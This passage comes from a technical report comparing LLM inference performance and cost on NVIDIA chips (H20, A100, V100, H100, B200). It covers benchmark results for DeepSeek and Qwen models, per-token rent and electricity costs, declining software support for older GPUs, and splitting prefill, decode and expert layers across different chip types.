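The exact ratio is less certain. The 271 figure is the highest from nine prompt lengths, and the same node reached only 183 at a million tokens. The B300 figure comes from another source, and LMSYS gives no chip count for it. The H20's speed and how it varies with prompt length both depend on how many guesses the model accepted. That number varies with the text, and the prompts were synthetic. An operator would also rarely choose the single-node layout, because it leaves little memory for other requests. In the two-node layout that LMSYS recommends for low-latency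 service, the B300 is 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast.

Without speculation, one request ran at about 38 tokens per second, or 26 milliseconds per token. Reading the active weights should take at most 1.3 milliseconds. If V4-Pro needs as many exchanges between chips as V3, and each takes the 33 microseconds that Liu measured, the exchanges add 4 milliseconds. That leaves about 20 milliseconds unexplained. The time was the same for 8,000 tokens of context as for a million, and rose only to between 32 and 39 milliseconds with 16 requests, so neither the cache nor arithmetic can account for much of the unexplained time. Most of it must be fixed overhead in each step, which is why speculation, which produces several tokens per step, made the system about four times as fast.

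V4-Pro's prefill speed is well below R1's. A node of H20s could process at most about 24,000 tokens per second for a model with V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters, before counting attention. V4-Pro reached 35% of that ceiling in its best run and 15% with a 4,000-token prompt. However, these runs processed one prompt at a time, and a busy service could combine short prompts. The delays are acceptable for chat but long for large documents. A user would wait 0.6 seconds for the first token with a 4,000-token prompt on two nodes, and 6 seconds with a 128,000-token prompt on four.

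In batched decode with 32 requests per chip, V4-Pro produces 760 tokens per second per chip, compared with 675 for R1 a year earlier, although V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many parameters. The larger H20's bandwidth and V4-Pro's 4-bit experts and compact cache each partly explain the improvement. Prompt length matters surprisingly little. With eight requests per chip on two nodes, throughput falls from 397 to 341 as prompts grow from 4,000 to 256,000 tokens.

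Software improvements account for much of the result. On four nodes with 32 requests per chip, throughput rose from 320 to 703 tokens per second per chip over successive versions. Merging two operations in the expert layers raised throughput by 44% in one comparison, because the chip no longer had to write an intermediate result to memory and read it back. Better placement of experts added 13.5% in another. An estimate based on the first version would have been less than half the throughput eventually reached.

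### The claim that the H20 is 20% faster

The claim that the H20 beats the H100 by over 20% at inference comes from Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, who published it on 9 November 2023. A lead of that size is close to the smaller H20's 19% advantage in memory bandwidth. It requires decode batches small enough that bandwidth limits speed, and prompts short enough that prefill takes little of the total time.

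In the most direct test, Meng and Pan (2026, *GQLA*) ran the same attention programs on an H800 and a 141 GB H20. The H800 has the H100's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, so it can stand in for the H100 in single-chip tests. They used 128 requests of 8,192 tokens each, at 16-bit precision. The table shows thousands of tokens processed per second for the attention in one layer only.

| Attention design | Tokens checked per step | H800 | H20 | H20 relative to H800 |
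|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query | 1 | 75 | 101 | 1.35 |
| Grouped-query | 2 | 148 | 145 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 261 | 47 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 272 | 54 | 0.20 |

The first row supports the claim. This version of the H20 has 43% more bandwidth than the H800, and most of that advantage translates into higher speed. At the same efficiency, the 96 GB version would be about 12% faster than the H800. The H20's lead here does not depend on a small batch, because the chip must read a separate cache for each request.

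Speculative decoding removes the H20's lead even with grouped-query attention. Checking two tokens per step almost doubles the H800's rate but raises the H20's by only 44%, because the H20 is limited by its computing power. With DeepSeek's attention, the H20 is 5.5 times slower than the H800 at one token per step and 5.0 times slower at two. The first figure is close to what StepFun's calculation suggested. Tests on a Qwen model with grouped-query attention and on a DeepSeek model could lead to opposite conclusions about which chip is faster.

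Batching also reverses the claim for whole models. On a dense model, the weights favour the H20 only up to a few dozen requests, and in the DeepSeek deployments above the H100 was ahead by about three to one. Long prompts have a similar effect. Meng and Pan also served a version of DeepSeek-V3.1 on one node of H20s that handled both phases, with answers of 512 tokens. The node produced 330 output tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts and 24 with 64,000-token prompts. With the longer prompts, it had to process 128 prompt tokens for every token it generated, and an H100 processes prompts three times as fast.

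Software overhead shrinks the H20's lead over the H100 even with one user at a time, where the claimed 20% lead should hold best. If an H100 reaches only the 27% of its bandwidth limit that Chen measured, and the rest of each step takes the same time on an H20, then the H20's 19% more bandwidth shortens each step by only about 4%. No published test compares the two chips on a whole model with the same software and a single user, so the 20% figure is unconfirmed even for this case. It is best read as an upper limit for the 96 GB H20.

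### Where the estimates go wrong

Bandwidth estimates for the H20 are usually too high, mainly because of attention arithmetic, communication and unoptimised kernels (the small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip).

Attention arithmetic is the easiest to predict. Meng and Pan calculated from the datasheets that, with one token per step, DeepSeek's attention would be 5.5 times slower on the H20 than on the H800. The measured ratio was the same, since both chips reached about 73% of their calculated speeds. An estimate for DeepSeek-V3 or R1 will be badly wrong if it omits this arithmetic, and including it gives a fairly close result for attention.

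Communication takes time in every deployment that uses more than one chip, and how much depends on the layout. When Ant Group spread R1's experts over 32 chips instead of 16, the share of expert traffic that stayed within a node fell from about half to a quarter. Throughput fell by 13% with 32 requests per chip, but with eight requests per chip it rose by 5% because each chip had fewer experts to read.

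Kernels cause larger errors, which are harder to predict because the same kernel can run efficiently on one chip and poorly on another. When an operator splits DeepSeek's 128 attention heads across the eight chips of a node, each chip gets 16, which fill only a quarter of a 64-row block and leave the rest as padding. The H800 has enough spare compute to process the padding, and in Meng and Pan's test it still reached 88% of its bandwidth limit, while the H20 reached only 19% of its own. Reducing the heads per chip from 128 to 64 doubled the H20's speed, as expected, but reducing them from 64 to 16 made almost no difference.

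Dege, Luo and colleagues (2025) fixed this in *FlashMLA-ETAP* by swapping the two sides of the multiplication, as Zhang did for the 4-bit cache. On H20s with 16 requests of 64,000 tokens, their kernel was 2.78 times as fast as DeepSeek's own and 5.24 times as fast as FlashAttention-3, a widely used alternative. They put attention at about 30% of a decode step at 16,000 tokens, so making attention 2.78 times as fast at that length would make the whole step about a quarter faster.

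Meng and Pan instead modified DeepSeek-V3.1 so that groups of attention heads share keys and values, which lets each chip store only its own part of the cache. On one chip's share of the work, attention ran 7.8 times as fast as with the padded kernel. The whole server produced 22% to 35% more output with the same number of requests, and 50% more when it used the freed memory for a larger batch. The model's average score on eight tests barely changed, at 77.8%, but its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 3.21 to 6.05. An operator would want to retrain the model before relying on it.

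With few users, it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from kernels and how much from communication, because every kernel and every exchange between chips takes a fixed time to start, and both delays add up. *NVIDIA H20 (8x)* (2025), a benchmark of one node running DeepSeek-V3.1, recorded 38 tokens per second for a single request, a fifth of the 195 that the estimate allows even after including Liu's communication delays. With 64 requests it recorded 865, a quarter of the 3,500 calculated from the time needed to read the weights. Ant Group's better-tuned system shows a similar shortfall at low load. With one request per chip, a step took about 43 milliseconds, of which reading the weights accounts for 11.

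Of the three causes, unoptimised kernels most often lead to errors in the estimates. They affect speed regardless of the number of users or the length of the prompt, and fixing them has mostly produced larger measured gains than reducing communication. They are also the easiest of the three for an operator to improve without new hardware. Because measured H20 speeds depend partly on the software available at the time, results from a newly released model are likely to understate what the same chips will do a few months later.

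## Measuring A100 and V100 fleets and what they cost to run

There are fewer published tests of very large models on NVIDIA's older chips than on the H20. Two groups have measured DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, on A100s. The largest model documented on V100s has 122 billion parameters, so the V100's speed on a frontier model has to be calculated.

### DeepSeek-R1 on A100s

The A100 cannot compute in R1's original FP8 format. Hartford and v2ray's *DeepSeek R1 AWQ* compresses the weights to 4 bits, small enough for one node of eight 80 GB A100s, and reports the model's speed on several kinds of node. Speeds in the table are in tokens per second, per user in every column but the last.

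| Chips | 1 request, 2-token prompt | 32 requests, 4,000-token prompts | 1 request, 63,000-token prompt | Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × A100 80 GB | 46.8 | 12.8 | 30.4 | 2,442 |
| 8 × H100 or H200 | 61.5 | 30.1 | 54.3 | 4,732 |
| 4 × H200 | 58.4 | 19.8 | 53.7 | 2,653 |
| 8 × L40S | 46.3 | out of memory | out of memory | 689 |

A single user on A100s gets 76% of the H100's speed, although the A100 has 61% of the H100's memory bandwidth. Reading the active weights takes about 1.2 milliseconds per token, and exchanges between chips take about 4 milliseconds at the delay Liu measured. The measured total is 21 milliseconds, so fixed software overhead probably accounts for most of it. The L40S result also suggests this, because the L40S is as fast as the A100 for one user despite having less than half the memory bandwidth and no fast links between chips.

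With 32 requests, the A100 node generates 410 tokens per second in total and the H100 node 963. These rates exclude prefill, the processing of prompts before generation starts. At the listed speed, the A100s need 54 seconds to process all 32 prompts and then 20 seconds to generate the 256-token answers, so some users would wait almost a minute for their first word.

R1 seems to lose little accuracy with 4-bit weights. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (2025) tested a different 4-bit format and found no significant loss on most reasoning benchmarks compared with the official 8-bit version.

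The Chinese delivery company Meituan switched from 8-bit floating point to 8-bit integers, which the A100 can multiply at twice its 16-bit speed. Meituan's *INT8 Quantization and Inference Optimization of DeepSeek R1 Model* describes expanding the FP8 weights to BF16 and then rounding them to INT8. Meituan tried using one scale for each 128-by-128 block of weights and one for each column. Block scales limit the rounding error caused by unusually large weights, but the chip has to convert back to floating point several times during each multiplication. Compared with BF16, throughput rose by 33% with block scales and by 50% with column scales.

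Meituan ran the BF16 version on one group of 32 A100s, which generated 3,342 tokens per second. It ran the column-scaled 8-bit version on two groups of 16, which together generated 5,036 tokens per second, or about 1,260 per eight-GPU node. The 8-bit version scored 95.6% on school mathematics problems and 87.2% on MMLU, both 0.1 points higher than the BF16 version.

Ant Group's H20 service also uses 32 chips for one full copy of the model and generates about 11,400 tokens per second, 2.3 times as many as Meituan's. The workloads were not matched, and Meituan was testing 8-bit code that SGLang had not yet adopted, so the difference due to hardware may be smaller.

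### One model on three generations of chips

The American cloud company Lambda ran the same test on A100s, H100s and B200s. It used Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model with 122 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active. The model's 16-bit weights take up 244 GB. Each system handled 32 requests at a time, with prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,024.

Lambda published two sets of results, apparently one for SGLang and one for vLLM. The table gives the better result for each system.

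| | 8 × A100 | 8 × H100 | 4 × B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens/s | 930 | 1,843 | 2,197 |
| Output tokens/s per chip | 116 | 230 | 549 |
| Input and output tokens/s | 8,372 | 16,589 | 19,770 |
| Average wait for first token (s) | 4.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Time per output token (ms) | 30 | 16 | 13 |

An A100 user gets about 33 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. Per chip, the H100 does 2.0 times the A100's work and the B200 does 4.7 times. Each speedup falls between the chip's advantage over the A100 in memory bandwidth (1.6 times for the H100 and 3.8 for the B200) and its advantage in 16-bit arithmetic (3.2 and 7.2 times). The roofline model predicts this for a mix of decode and prefill.

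The choice of software changed the results by up to 25%. In the A100's worse run, the slowest 1% of requests waited at least 105 seconds for their first token, probably because the program was still compiling its kernels.

### What people run on V100s

1CatAI's *1Cat-vLLM* is a version of vLLM that Chinese developers maintain specifically for the V100. Their main reference machine has four 32 GB V100s and runs Qwen models with 27, 35 and 122 billion parameters, all with 4-bit weights and up to 256,000 tokens of context. By default, the 122-billion-parameter model handles one request at a time. The developers allow four at once only for a 27-billion-parameter model. The first request after startup can take one to three minutes.

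E2E Networks, an Indian cloud company, tested seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on four V100s. It used only four simultaneous clients and short prompts of 128 tokens.

No one seems to have documented running a 671-billion-parameter model on V100s. With 4-bit weights, it would need two nodes, or 16 chips. By the method used earlier, reading the active weights would take 1.4 milliseconds per token and exchanging data would take 4 milliseconds, which would limit a single user to about 185 tokens per second.

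The two nodes have enough memory for about 12 simultaneous requests, each with a 4,096-token prompt and a 1,536-token answer. Generating one token for every request takes at least 17 milliseconds, including cache reads, so the nodes could generate at most about 710 tokens per second.

The A100 node in Hartford and v2ray's test reached 24% of the equivalent ceiling with one request and 29% with 32 requests. At the same efficiency, the V100s would give a single user about 45 tokens per second, or 12 users about 17 each. These speeds would be usable, but the 12-user total of about 210 tokens per second is very low for 16 chips. These estimates assume that someone writes the software, because the standard programs no longer run on the V100.

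### What ages a chip besides speed

Nearly all AI software for NVIDIA chips depends on CUDA, the company's set of compilers and libraries. According to NVIDIA's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support*, CUDA 13.0 cannot compile programs for Volta, the V100's generation. Programs built with CUDA 12.9 or earlier still run, and NVIDIA will support a driver for these chips until mid-2028.

Other developers then reduced their support for Volta, including those of PyTorch, the framework in which most researchers write their models. PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* explains that an NVIDIA library had dropped Volta, so PyTorch could not update the library without doing the same. According to PyTorch's *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)*, the next release supports Volta only in a legacy version built with CUDA 12.6.

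The serving programs have gone further:

- **vLLM.** A user's log from May 2025, in *Why is this not working?*, shows vLLM's new engine rejecting chips older than the A100 and falling back to its old one. From version 0.20, vLLM does not officially support the V100 at all, even with CUDA 12.6, according to a reply in *Support for V100 (sm 70) on vllm 0.20*.
- **SGLang.** The hardware that SGLang recommends for DeepSeek-R1 does not include the V100.

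V100 owners can keep running the software they have, but each new model design needs new code. 1CatAI had to supply its own attention kernel and 4-bit multiplication. It builds on CUDA 12.8, a version for which PyTorch no longer supports the V100. The A100 is in a much better position because current versions of CUDA and PyTorch still support it.

Kernels can be missing even on a supported chip. DeepSeek wrote its fast attention kernel, FlashMLA, for Hopper. The A100 test above used a volunteer-written port, which Hartford and v2ray call unoptimised. The lack of optimisation may explain part of the A100's larger deficit on the 63,000-token prompt. The 4-bit model also needed a code change to stop intermediate results from overflowing in FP16.

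Newer number formats widen the gap. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025), a Blackwell chip generated 9,087 tokens per second with 8-bit experts and 16-bit attention. Reducing the experts to 4 bits and attention to 8 bits raised the rate to the figure of about 13,000 mentioned earlier.

When chips have less memory, operators need more of them to run a model, and the chips spend more time exchanging data. The H200 differs from the H100 mainly in its larger and faster memory. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports that, at 75 tokens per second per user, each H200 processes 647 tokens of DeepSeek-R1 traffic per second. The costs in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* imply about 224 tokens per second for each H100 at nearly the same speed per user. Differences in software probably explain part of that gap.

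Slow links between chips reduce speed most during prefill, when the chips exchange results for thousands of tokens at once. The L40S node in the table above matched the A100s for one user but processed prompts at less than a third of their speed.

Large groups of chips also fail more often, because a model split across all of them stops when any one chip fails. If each chip had a 1% chance of failing in a given month, a group of four would have a 4% chance of losing at least one, and a group of 16 would have a 15% chance. Spare parts are also harder to find for the V100, which dates from 2017.

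### Turning throughput into cost

The cost of a token follows from the price of a chip and its speed:

dollars per million tokens = hourly price per chip / (tokens per second per chip × 3,600 / 1,000,000)

SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1* uses the same formula. In Lambda's test, an H100 processed 2,074 tokens per second, or 7.47 million an hour. At $3.28 an hour for the H100, a million tokens cost $0.44.

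Cost per million tokens depends heavily on whether input tokens are counted. SemiAnalysis usually counts both input and output tokens, as do the costs below. With 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, counting only output tokens makes the cost per million about nine times as high. This probably explains why SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* gives $4.38 per million while its comparison page gives $0.44 at a similar speed.

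Whether the calculation uses the cost of owning a chip or the price of renting one matters almost as much. SemiAnalysis estimates that a large cloud company pays $1.17 an hour to own and run an H100. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports much higher September rents from the compute-trading platform Ornn, at $3.28 an hour for an H100, $4.56 for an H200 and $6.75 for a B200.

Prices for older chips are less precise. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a November median of $1.60 for chips released from 2020 to 2023, including the A100 and the H100, and $1.06 for a "Legacy" group of older chips. The tables use $1.06 for the V100 and $1.60 for the A100, though the A100 figure may be too high. The only H20 price is StepFun's estimate of $0.80 from July 2025.

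### Electricity per token

Power in watts divided by tokens per second gives joules per token. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so one joule per token is 0.28 kWh per million tokens. At an assumed $0.08 per kWh, that costs about 2.2 cents.

A chip's rated power excludes the power used by the processors, fans, network equipment and cooling that support it. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Chip Comparison* lists tokens per second per megawatt and tokens per second per chip. Dividing the second by the first gives about 1,370 W for an H100 and 1,710 W for a B200, roughly twice their rated power. The calculations here use exactly twice the rated power for the older chips and the H20, which is 600 W for a V100 and 800 W for an A100 or H20.

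For Lambda's test of the 122-billion-parameter model, the results are:

| | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent per chip-hour | $1.60 | $3.28 | $6.75 |
| Rent per million tokens | $0.42 | $0.44 | $0.38 |
| Joules per token | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Electricity per million tokens | $0.017 | $0.015 | $0.008 |

At these rents, a customer pays almost the same per token on all three chips, even though the B200 uses less than half as much electricity per token as the A100. Electricity is 2% to 4% of the rent, so renters have little reason to care about energy efficiency.

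This near-equality does not hold for larger models. On DeepSeek-R1 at 45 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis measured 5,215 tokens per second on a B200 and 739 on an H100. At September rental prices, a million tokens cost $0.36 on the B200 and $1.23 on the H100. Each token takes 0.33 joules on the B200 and 1.85 on the H100. SemiAnalysis warns that it counts only some of the chips when a system splits prefill from decode, so such ratios are approximate.

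No one has run DeepSeek's model on all five types of chip under the same conditions, but we can use the measured prefill and decode rates to estimate how long each would take to handle the same request. The estimated time is the prompt length (4,096 tokens) divided by the prefill rate, plus the answer length (1,536 tokens) divided by the decode rate.

| Chip | Tokens/s per chip | Tokens/s per user | Rent per million tokens | Joules per token | Electricity per million tokens |
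|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (calculated) | 37 | 17 | $8.00 | 16 | $0.36 |
| A100, 4-bit | 130 | 13 | $3.40 | 6.2 | $0.14 |
| H20 96 GB | 1,360 | 15 | $0.16 | 0.59 | $0.013 |
| H100 | 4,150 | 17 | $0.22 | 0.33 | $0.007 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 20,800 | – | $0.09 | 0.09 | $0.002 |

The V100 row uses the efficiency measured in the A100 test. The GB200 row uses the B200's rental price and LMSYS's rates for 2,000-token prompts, so the GB200's true cost is probably somewhat higher.

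The H20 is cheaper per token than the H100 in this comparison, but the H20 rental price used is more than a year old. An H100 generates about three times as many tokens per hour, so the H20 stays cheaper only while it rents for less than about $1.08 an hour.

The A100's figures greatly understate what its hardware can do, because they come from a single node running volunteers' kernels with 32 requests, while the H20 and H100 figures come from highly tuned systems with far larger batches. Using Meituan's output rate for decode lowers the A100's estimated electricity use to about 3.3 joules per token, which costs about 7 cents per million tokens. Tuning could reduce it further, since an A100 has twice the H20's 8-bit arithmetic speed, though only half its memory bandwidth.

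All these costs assume that the chips are always busy. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* makes the same assumption and puts self-hosting on rented chips at $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens. If a rented chip is busy only half the time, its cost per token doubles. Idle time costs less for an owner who has already paid for the chip, because an idle chip draws less power.

### When an old chip is worth running

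An old chip that is already paid for is worth running if its power costs less per token than renting newer capacity. The purchase price does not matter, because switching the chip off would not recover it.

An A100 uses about 6.4 cents of electricity an hour and an H100 rents for $3.28, so the A100 needs to do only 2% of the H100's work to justify its power bill. It does 50% on the 122-billion-parameter model. On DeepSeek-R1 the margin is much smaller: the A100 does 3% with Hartford and v2ray's rates and 6% with Meituan's decode rate. If staff, space and repairs add 10 cents an hour, the threshold rises to 5%, between the two DeepSeek-R1 estimates.

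Running DeepSeek-R1 on V100s would cost about 36 cents per million tokens for power alone, more than the per-token cost of renting either H20s or H100s. Software about twice as efficient could reverse this, but few developers still write for the V100. V100s make more sense for small models that fit on one to four chips.

A shortage of newer chips makes older ones more valuable. 정 attributes a 22% rise in the H100's rent in one month to companies being unable to get enough newer chips. By 22 November the rent had risen nearly 60% in a year, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), though some analysts linked the increase to tighter credit. If H100s rented for $1.17, SemiAnalysis's estimate of their cost to a large owner, an A100 would have to do 5.5% of an H100's work instead of 2%.

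Despite the shortage, Sarı's median rent for the oldest chips, the "Legacy" group, fell from $1.77 in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, while the median for the newest chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45. Rents for newer chips may now be starting to fall too. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus at the end of November.

If an operator cannot rent newer chips at any price, for example because of export controls, an old chip is worth running whenever its tokens are worth more than the electricity used to generate them. A company with no alternative might accept even the V100's 36 cents per million tokens.

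Scarce power has the opposite effect if new chips are available. A megawatt of B200s does 2.2 times the work of a megawatt of A100s on Lambda's workload, and 5.6 times the work of a megawatt of H100s in SemiAnalysis' R1 test. When a site has no spare power, each kilowatt-hour an A100 uses costs the owner what a newer chip could have earned with it. A B200 that rents for $6.75 an hour and costs $1.95 an hour to own earns about $2.80 per kilowatt-hour. If electricity is valued at that rate, the A100's electricity on the Qwen model would cost about $0.60 per million tokens, more than the $0.38 per million tokens it costs to rent a B200. The two costs are equal at about $1.80 per kilowatt-hour, far above any normal electricity price.

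Many owners cannot make that swap because a building wired and cooled for 400 W chips may not support 1,000 W ones. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* cites limited power and older infrastructure as reasons older chips still make money. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, has signed contracts to rent out A100s into 2029, nine years after it deployed them.

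## Dividing the work between different chips

An operator with several kinds of chips can split each request between them. A chip with fast arithmetic can process the prompt (prefill), and an H20 can generate the answer (decode). Ant Group and DeepSeek already run prefill and decode on separate nodes, but each company uses the same type of chip for both.

### Prefill on one chip, decode on another

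Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2023), in *Splitwise*, proposed giving each phase its own generation of chip. They assigned prompts to H100s and answers to A100s. The H100's lead over the A100 is larger in arithmetic than in bandwidth, so prefill makes better use of it. A request goes through four steps:

1. A scheduler chooses a prefill machine and a decode machine.
2. The prefill machine works through the prompt layer by layer. When it finishes a layer, it sends that layer's part of the KV cache to the decode machine while it computes the next.
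3. After the last layer, the prefill machine produces the first token of the answer and sends the rest of the cache.
4. The decode machine writes the remaining tokens, and the prefill machine frees its memory for another prompt.

On real machines, the transfer added only 5 to 8 milliseconds to the delay a user experiences. The mixed clusters were simulated, and fast network links between H100 and A100 machines were not readily available at the time. The simulated designs, some of which used only one type of chip, achieved up to 1.4 times the throughput of existing clusters at 20% lower cost.

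### How fast the link has to be

The cache of a model like DeepSeek-V3.2 takes up 70 KB per token, so a 32,000-token prompt produces 2.24 GB. In the SGLang team's benchmark, a node of H100s read 50,300 prompt tokens per second. At that rate, the node would read this prompt in about 0.64 seconds and produce 3.5 GB of cache per second, or 28 gigabits per second (Gb/s).

A link faster than 28 Gb/s can keep up with prefill, so the only delay left is sending the last layer's share, about 37 MB. But some software sends nothing until prefill ends, which adds the whole transfer to the wait for the first token. One of vLLM's connectors works this way, according to *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026).

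| Link | Delay if sent layer by layer | Delay if sent after prefill |
|---|---|---|
| 25 Gb/s | 90 ms | 720 ms |
| 100 Gb/s | 3 ms | 180 ms |
| 800 Gb/s | under 1 ms | 22 ms |

Keeping the delay below a tenth of the prefill time requires about 280 Gb/s of bandwidth without layer-by-layer sending. Liu's H20 nodes each have 800 Gb/s, which is enough even without it. The estimate covers one node and one pass over the prompt. In a long conversation, some systems resend the full cache at every turn, which would be 9 GB each time for a 128,000-token context.

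The required speed depends mostly on the model's attention design. In *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University measured how fast models produce cache on nodes of eight H200s. With 32,000-token prompts, the Chinese models Qwen3-235B and MiniMax-M2.5 produced 33 Gb/s and 60 Gb/s. Ring-2.5-1T produced only 2.6 Gb/s, because seven in eight of its layers use fixed-size summaries, as most of Kimi K3's do. Ordinary Ethernet is fast enough for such a model, so the two kinds of chip can be in different data centres.

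### H200s reading for H20s

The test most relevant to a Chinese operator comes from the same study. It compares 96 H20s with a mixed system in which a link of about 100 Gb/s connects 32 H200s to 64 H20s. Both systems run an internal Moonshot model with a trillion parameters, using prompts that average 27,000 tokens and answers of 1,024 tokens.

| | 96 H20s | H200s read all prompts | H200s read long prompts only |
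|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes for prefill | 9 H20 | 4 H200 | 4 H200 and 3 H20 |
| Nodes for decode | 3 H20 | 8 H20 | 5 H20 |
| Requests per second | 2.11 | 2.45 | 3.24 |
| Average wait for first token (s) | 4.44 | 1.74 | 2.22 |

Sending all prompts to the H200s raises throughput by only 16%. The eight H20 nodes could generate answers for 6.25 requests per second, but the H200s can process prompts for only 2.45, so most of the decode capacity is idle. The best system sends the H200s only prompts above 19,400 tokens, about half of all requests, and raises throughput by 54%. The caches use 13% of the link's capacity. Moonshot calculated these results from the measured speed of each part and did not run the whole system under load.

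At equal cost, the gain falls to about 15%, which implies that Moonshot priced an H200 at about twice the price of an H20. The mixed system would lose its cost advantage if an H200 cost more than 2.6 times as much as an H20. StepFun estimated that an H800 costs 2.5 times as much as an H20, which is close to that limit, so the saving could easily disappear. The price ratio matters less to an operator that already owns H20s and can obtain only a few H200s.

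### Separating attention from experts

Operators can also divide decode between chips, running attention on some and the expert layers on others. Larger batches make the expert layers more efficient but not attention, which reads a separate cache for each request. However, each expert receives only a fraction of the batch, which limits the gain.

*MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with Mixtral 8x22B, which sends each token to 2 of its 8 experts. An A100 needs about 156 tokens per expert to keep its arithmetic units busy. A batch of 156 gives each expert an average of 39 tokens, so the expert layers use at most 25% of the chip's arithmetic speed. With DeepSeek, which sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, they would use about 3% for the same batch.

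A system built at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, puts attention and experts on different chips. Several attention nodes feed the same experts, so the expert chips receive enough tokens to use their arithmetic units well. Tokens travel to the experts and back in every layer. To avoid idle time, the system splits each batch into smaller ones, so that the attention chips can work on one while the expert chips work on another. If a transfer takes less than half as long as the computation on either side, three small batches are enough to hide it. In tests on 80 GB chips of the A100's generation, using two small batches instead of one raised throughput by a factor of 1.9, and adding a third raised it by a further 10% to 38%.

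For the mixed version, Zhu and colleagues used H20s for attention and L40S cards for the experts. At their prices, the H20 offers 2.8 times as much bandwidth per dollar as the L40S, while the L40S offers 4.2 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the H20. The combination generated up to 3.24 times as many tokens per dollar as vLLM on H20s alone, and up to 1.86 times as many as TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving program. But the same split with only one type of chip had already outperformed TensorRT-LLM by a factor of 1.28 to 1.90, so much of the gain probably comes from the larger expert batches. The tests also allowed 150 milliseconds per token, which is slow for a chat service.

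The L40S isn't freely available in China either. Its 362 TFLOP/s at 16 bits give it a TPP of 5,792, which puts it in the upper tier of the export rules.

The H20 may not be the best chip for this pairing. *AFD-Ledger* (2026) models a published deployment that combines H20s with L40S cards and estimates 96,700 tokens per second, compared with 66,100 for H20s alone. When the choice of chips was unrestricted, the selected configuration used L20s instead of H20s and reached 148,100 tokens per second in the model.

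*Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* describes a model that StepFun designed for this kind of split, with 321 billion parameters, of which 38 billion are active. On 32 Hopper chips, half for attention and half for experts, it generated 4,039 tokens per second per chip with a context of about 4,000 tokens and a limit of 50 milliseconds per token. DeepSeek-V3's best published rate under the same time limit was 2,324. The test did not mix chip types, so StepFun only calculated the costs of mixing them, assuming perfect use of every chip and no communication overhead. The table gives costs in dollars per million output tokens at a context of about 8,000 tokens.

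| Model | H800 only | H20 only | Cheaper chip for each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.143 | 0.075 | 0.062 (attention on H20) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.068 | 0.164 | 0.068 (all on H800) |
| Step-3 | 0.063 | 0.080 | 0.055 (attention on H20) |

Mixing chips saves 13% to 17% over the better single chip for Qwen and Step-3, but nothing for DeepSeek-V3, whose attention needs too much arithmetic for the H20. StepFun's measurements of the attention layers are consistent with this. The H20 took 1.6 times as long as the H800 for Step-3, 2.1 times for Qwen and 3.4 times for DeepSeek-V3. At StepFun's prices, the H20 is cheaper to use than the H800 if it takes less than 2.5 times as long, as it did for Step-3 and Qwen. The A800 took 1.9 times as long as the H800 for Step-3 and 2.1 times for Qwen. It costs slightly less than the H20, so older A800s are about as good a choice for running these models'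 attention layers.

Researchers disagree about whether the split is worthwhile. Hadidi (2026), in *Should You Split Decode?*, notes that ByteDance reports using it on nearly 10,000 GPUs. He also cites *FastAFD* (2026), which measured 1.35 to 1.45 times the throughput per GPU of a well-tuned ordinary system. But in Hadidi's model, this advantage becomes a 6% loss when both systems use their best layout for the same number of GPUs. In his main comparisons, which used chips mostly newer than the H20, he found no gain above the 9% that he treats as too small to count. The evidence for separating prefill from decode is much stronger.

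### Where mixing fails

The attention–expert split is the first to become unworkable as links get slower. To produce a token every 50 milliseconds, Step-3 must finish each stage of a layer within 272 microseconds, including communication. With 2,048 tokens in each small batch, about 44 MB must pass between the attention chips and each group of eight expert chips in that time, which requires roughly 1,300 Gb/s. That is 46 times the speed the prefill–decode split needed in the estimate above, and more than the 800 Gb/s of Liu's H20 nodes.

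Prefill and decode can run on separate chips joined by a slower link, but this doesn't speed up every request. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) models A100s that process prompts and send the results over a 25 Gb/s link to a different chip for decode. The transfer takes up to 0.21 milliseconds per prompt token, or 2.1 seconds for 10,000 tokens. When the answer is short, the faster decode chip doesn't save enough time to make up for that delay.

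Dividing the work between different chips also makes it harder to adapt to changes in demand. A fleet with one type of chip can switch nodes between prefill and decode as prompts and answers change in length, but a chip specialised for one phase runs the other badly. When Patel, Choukse and colleagues ran a simulated mixed cluster on a workload it was not designed for, throughput fell by 7%. Hadidi puts the median loss at 36% when the operator also has to choose hardware before knowing which models it will run, and at 9% if the operator can rearrange the same chips for each new model.

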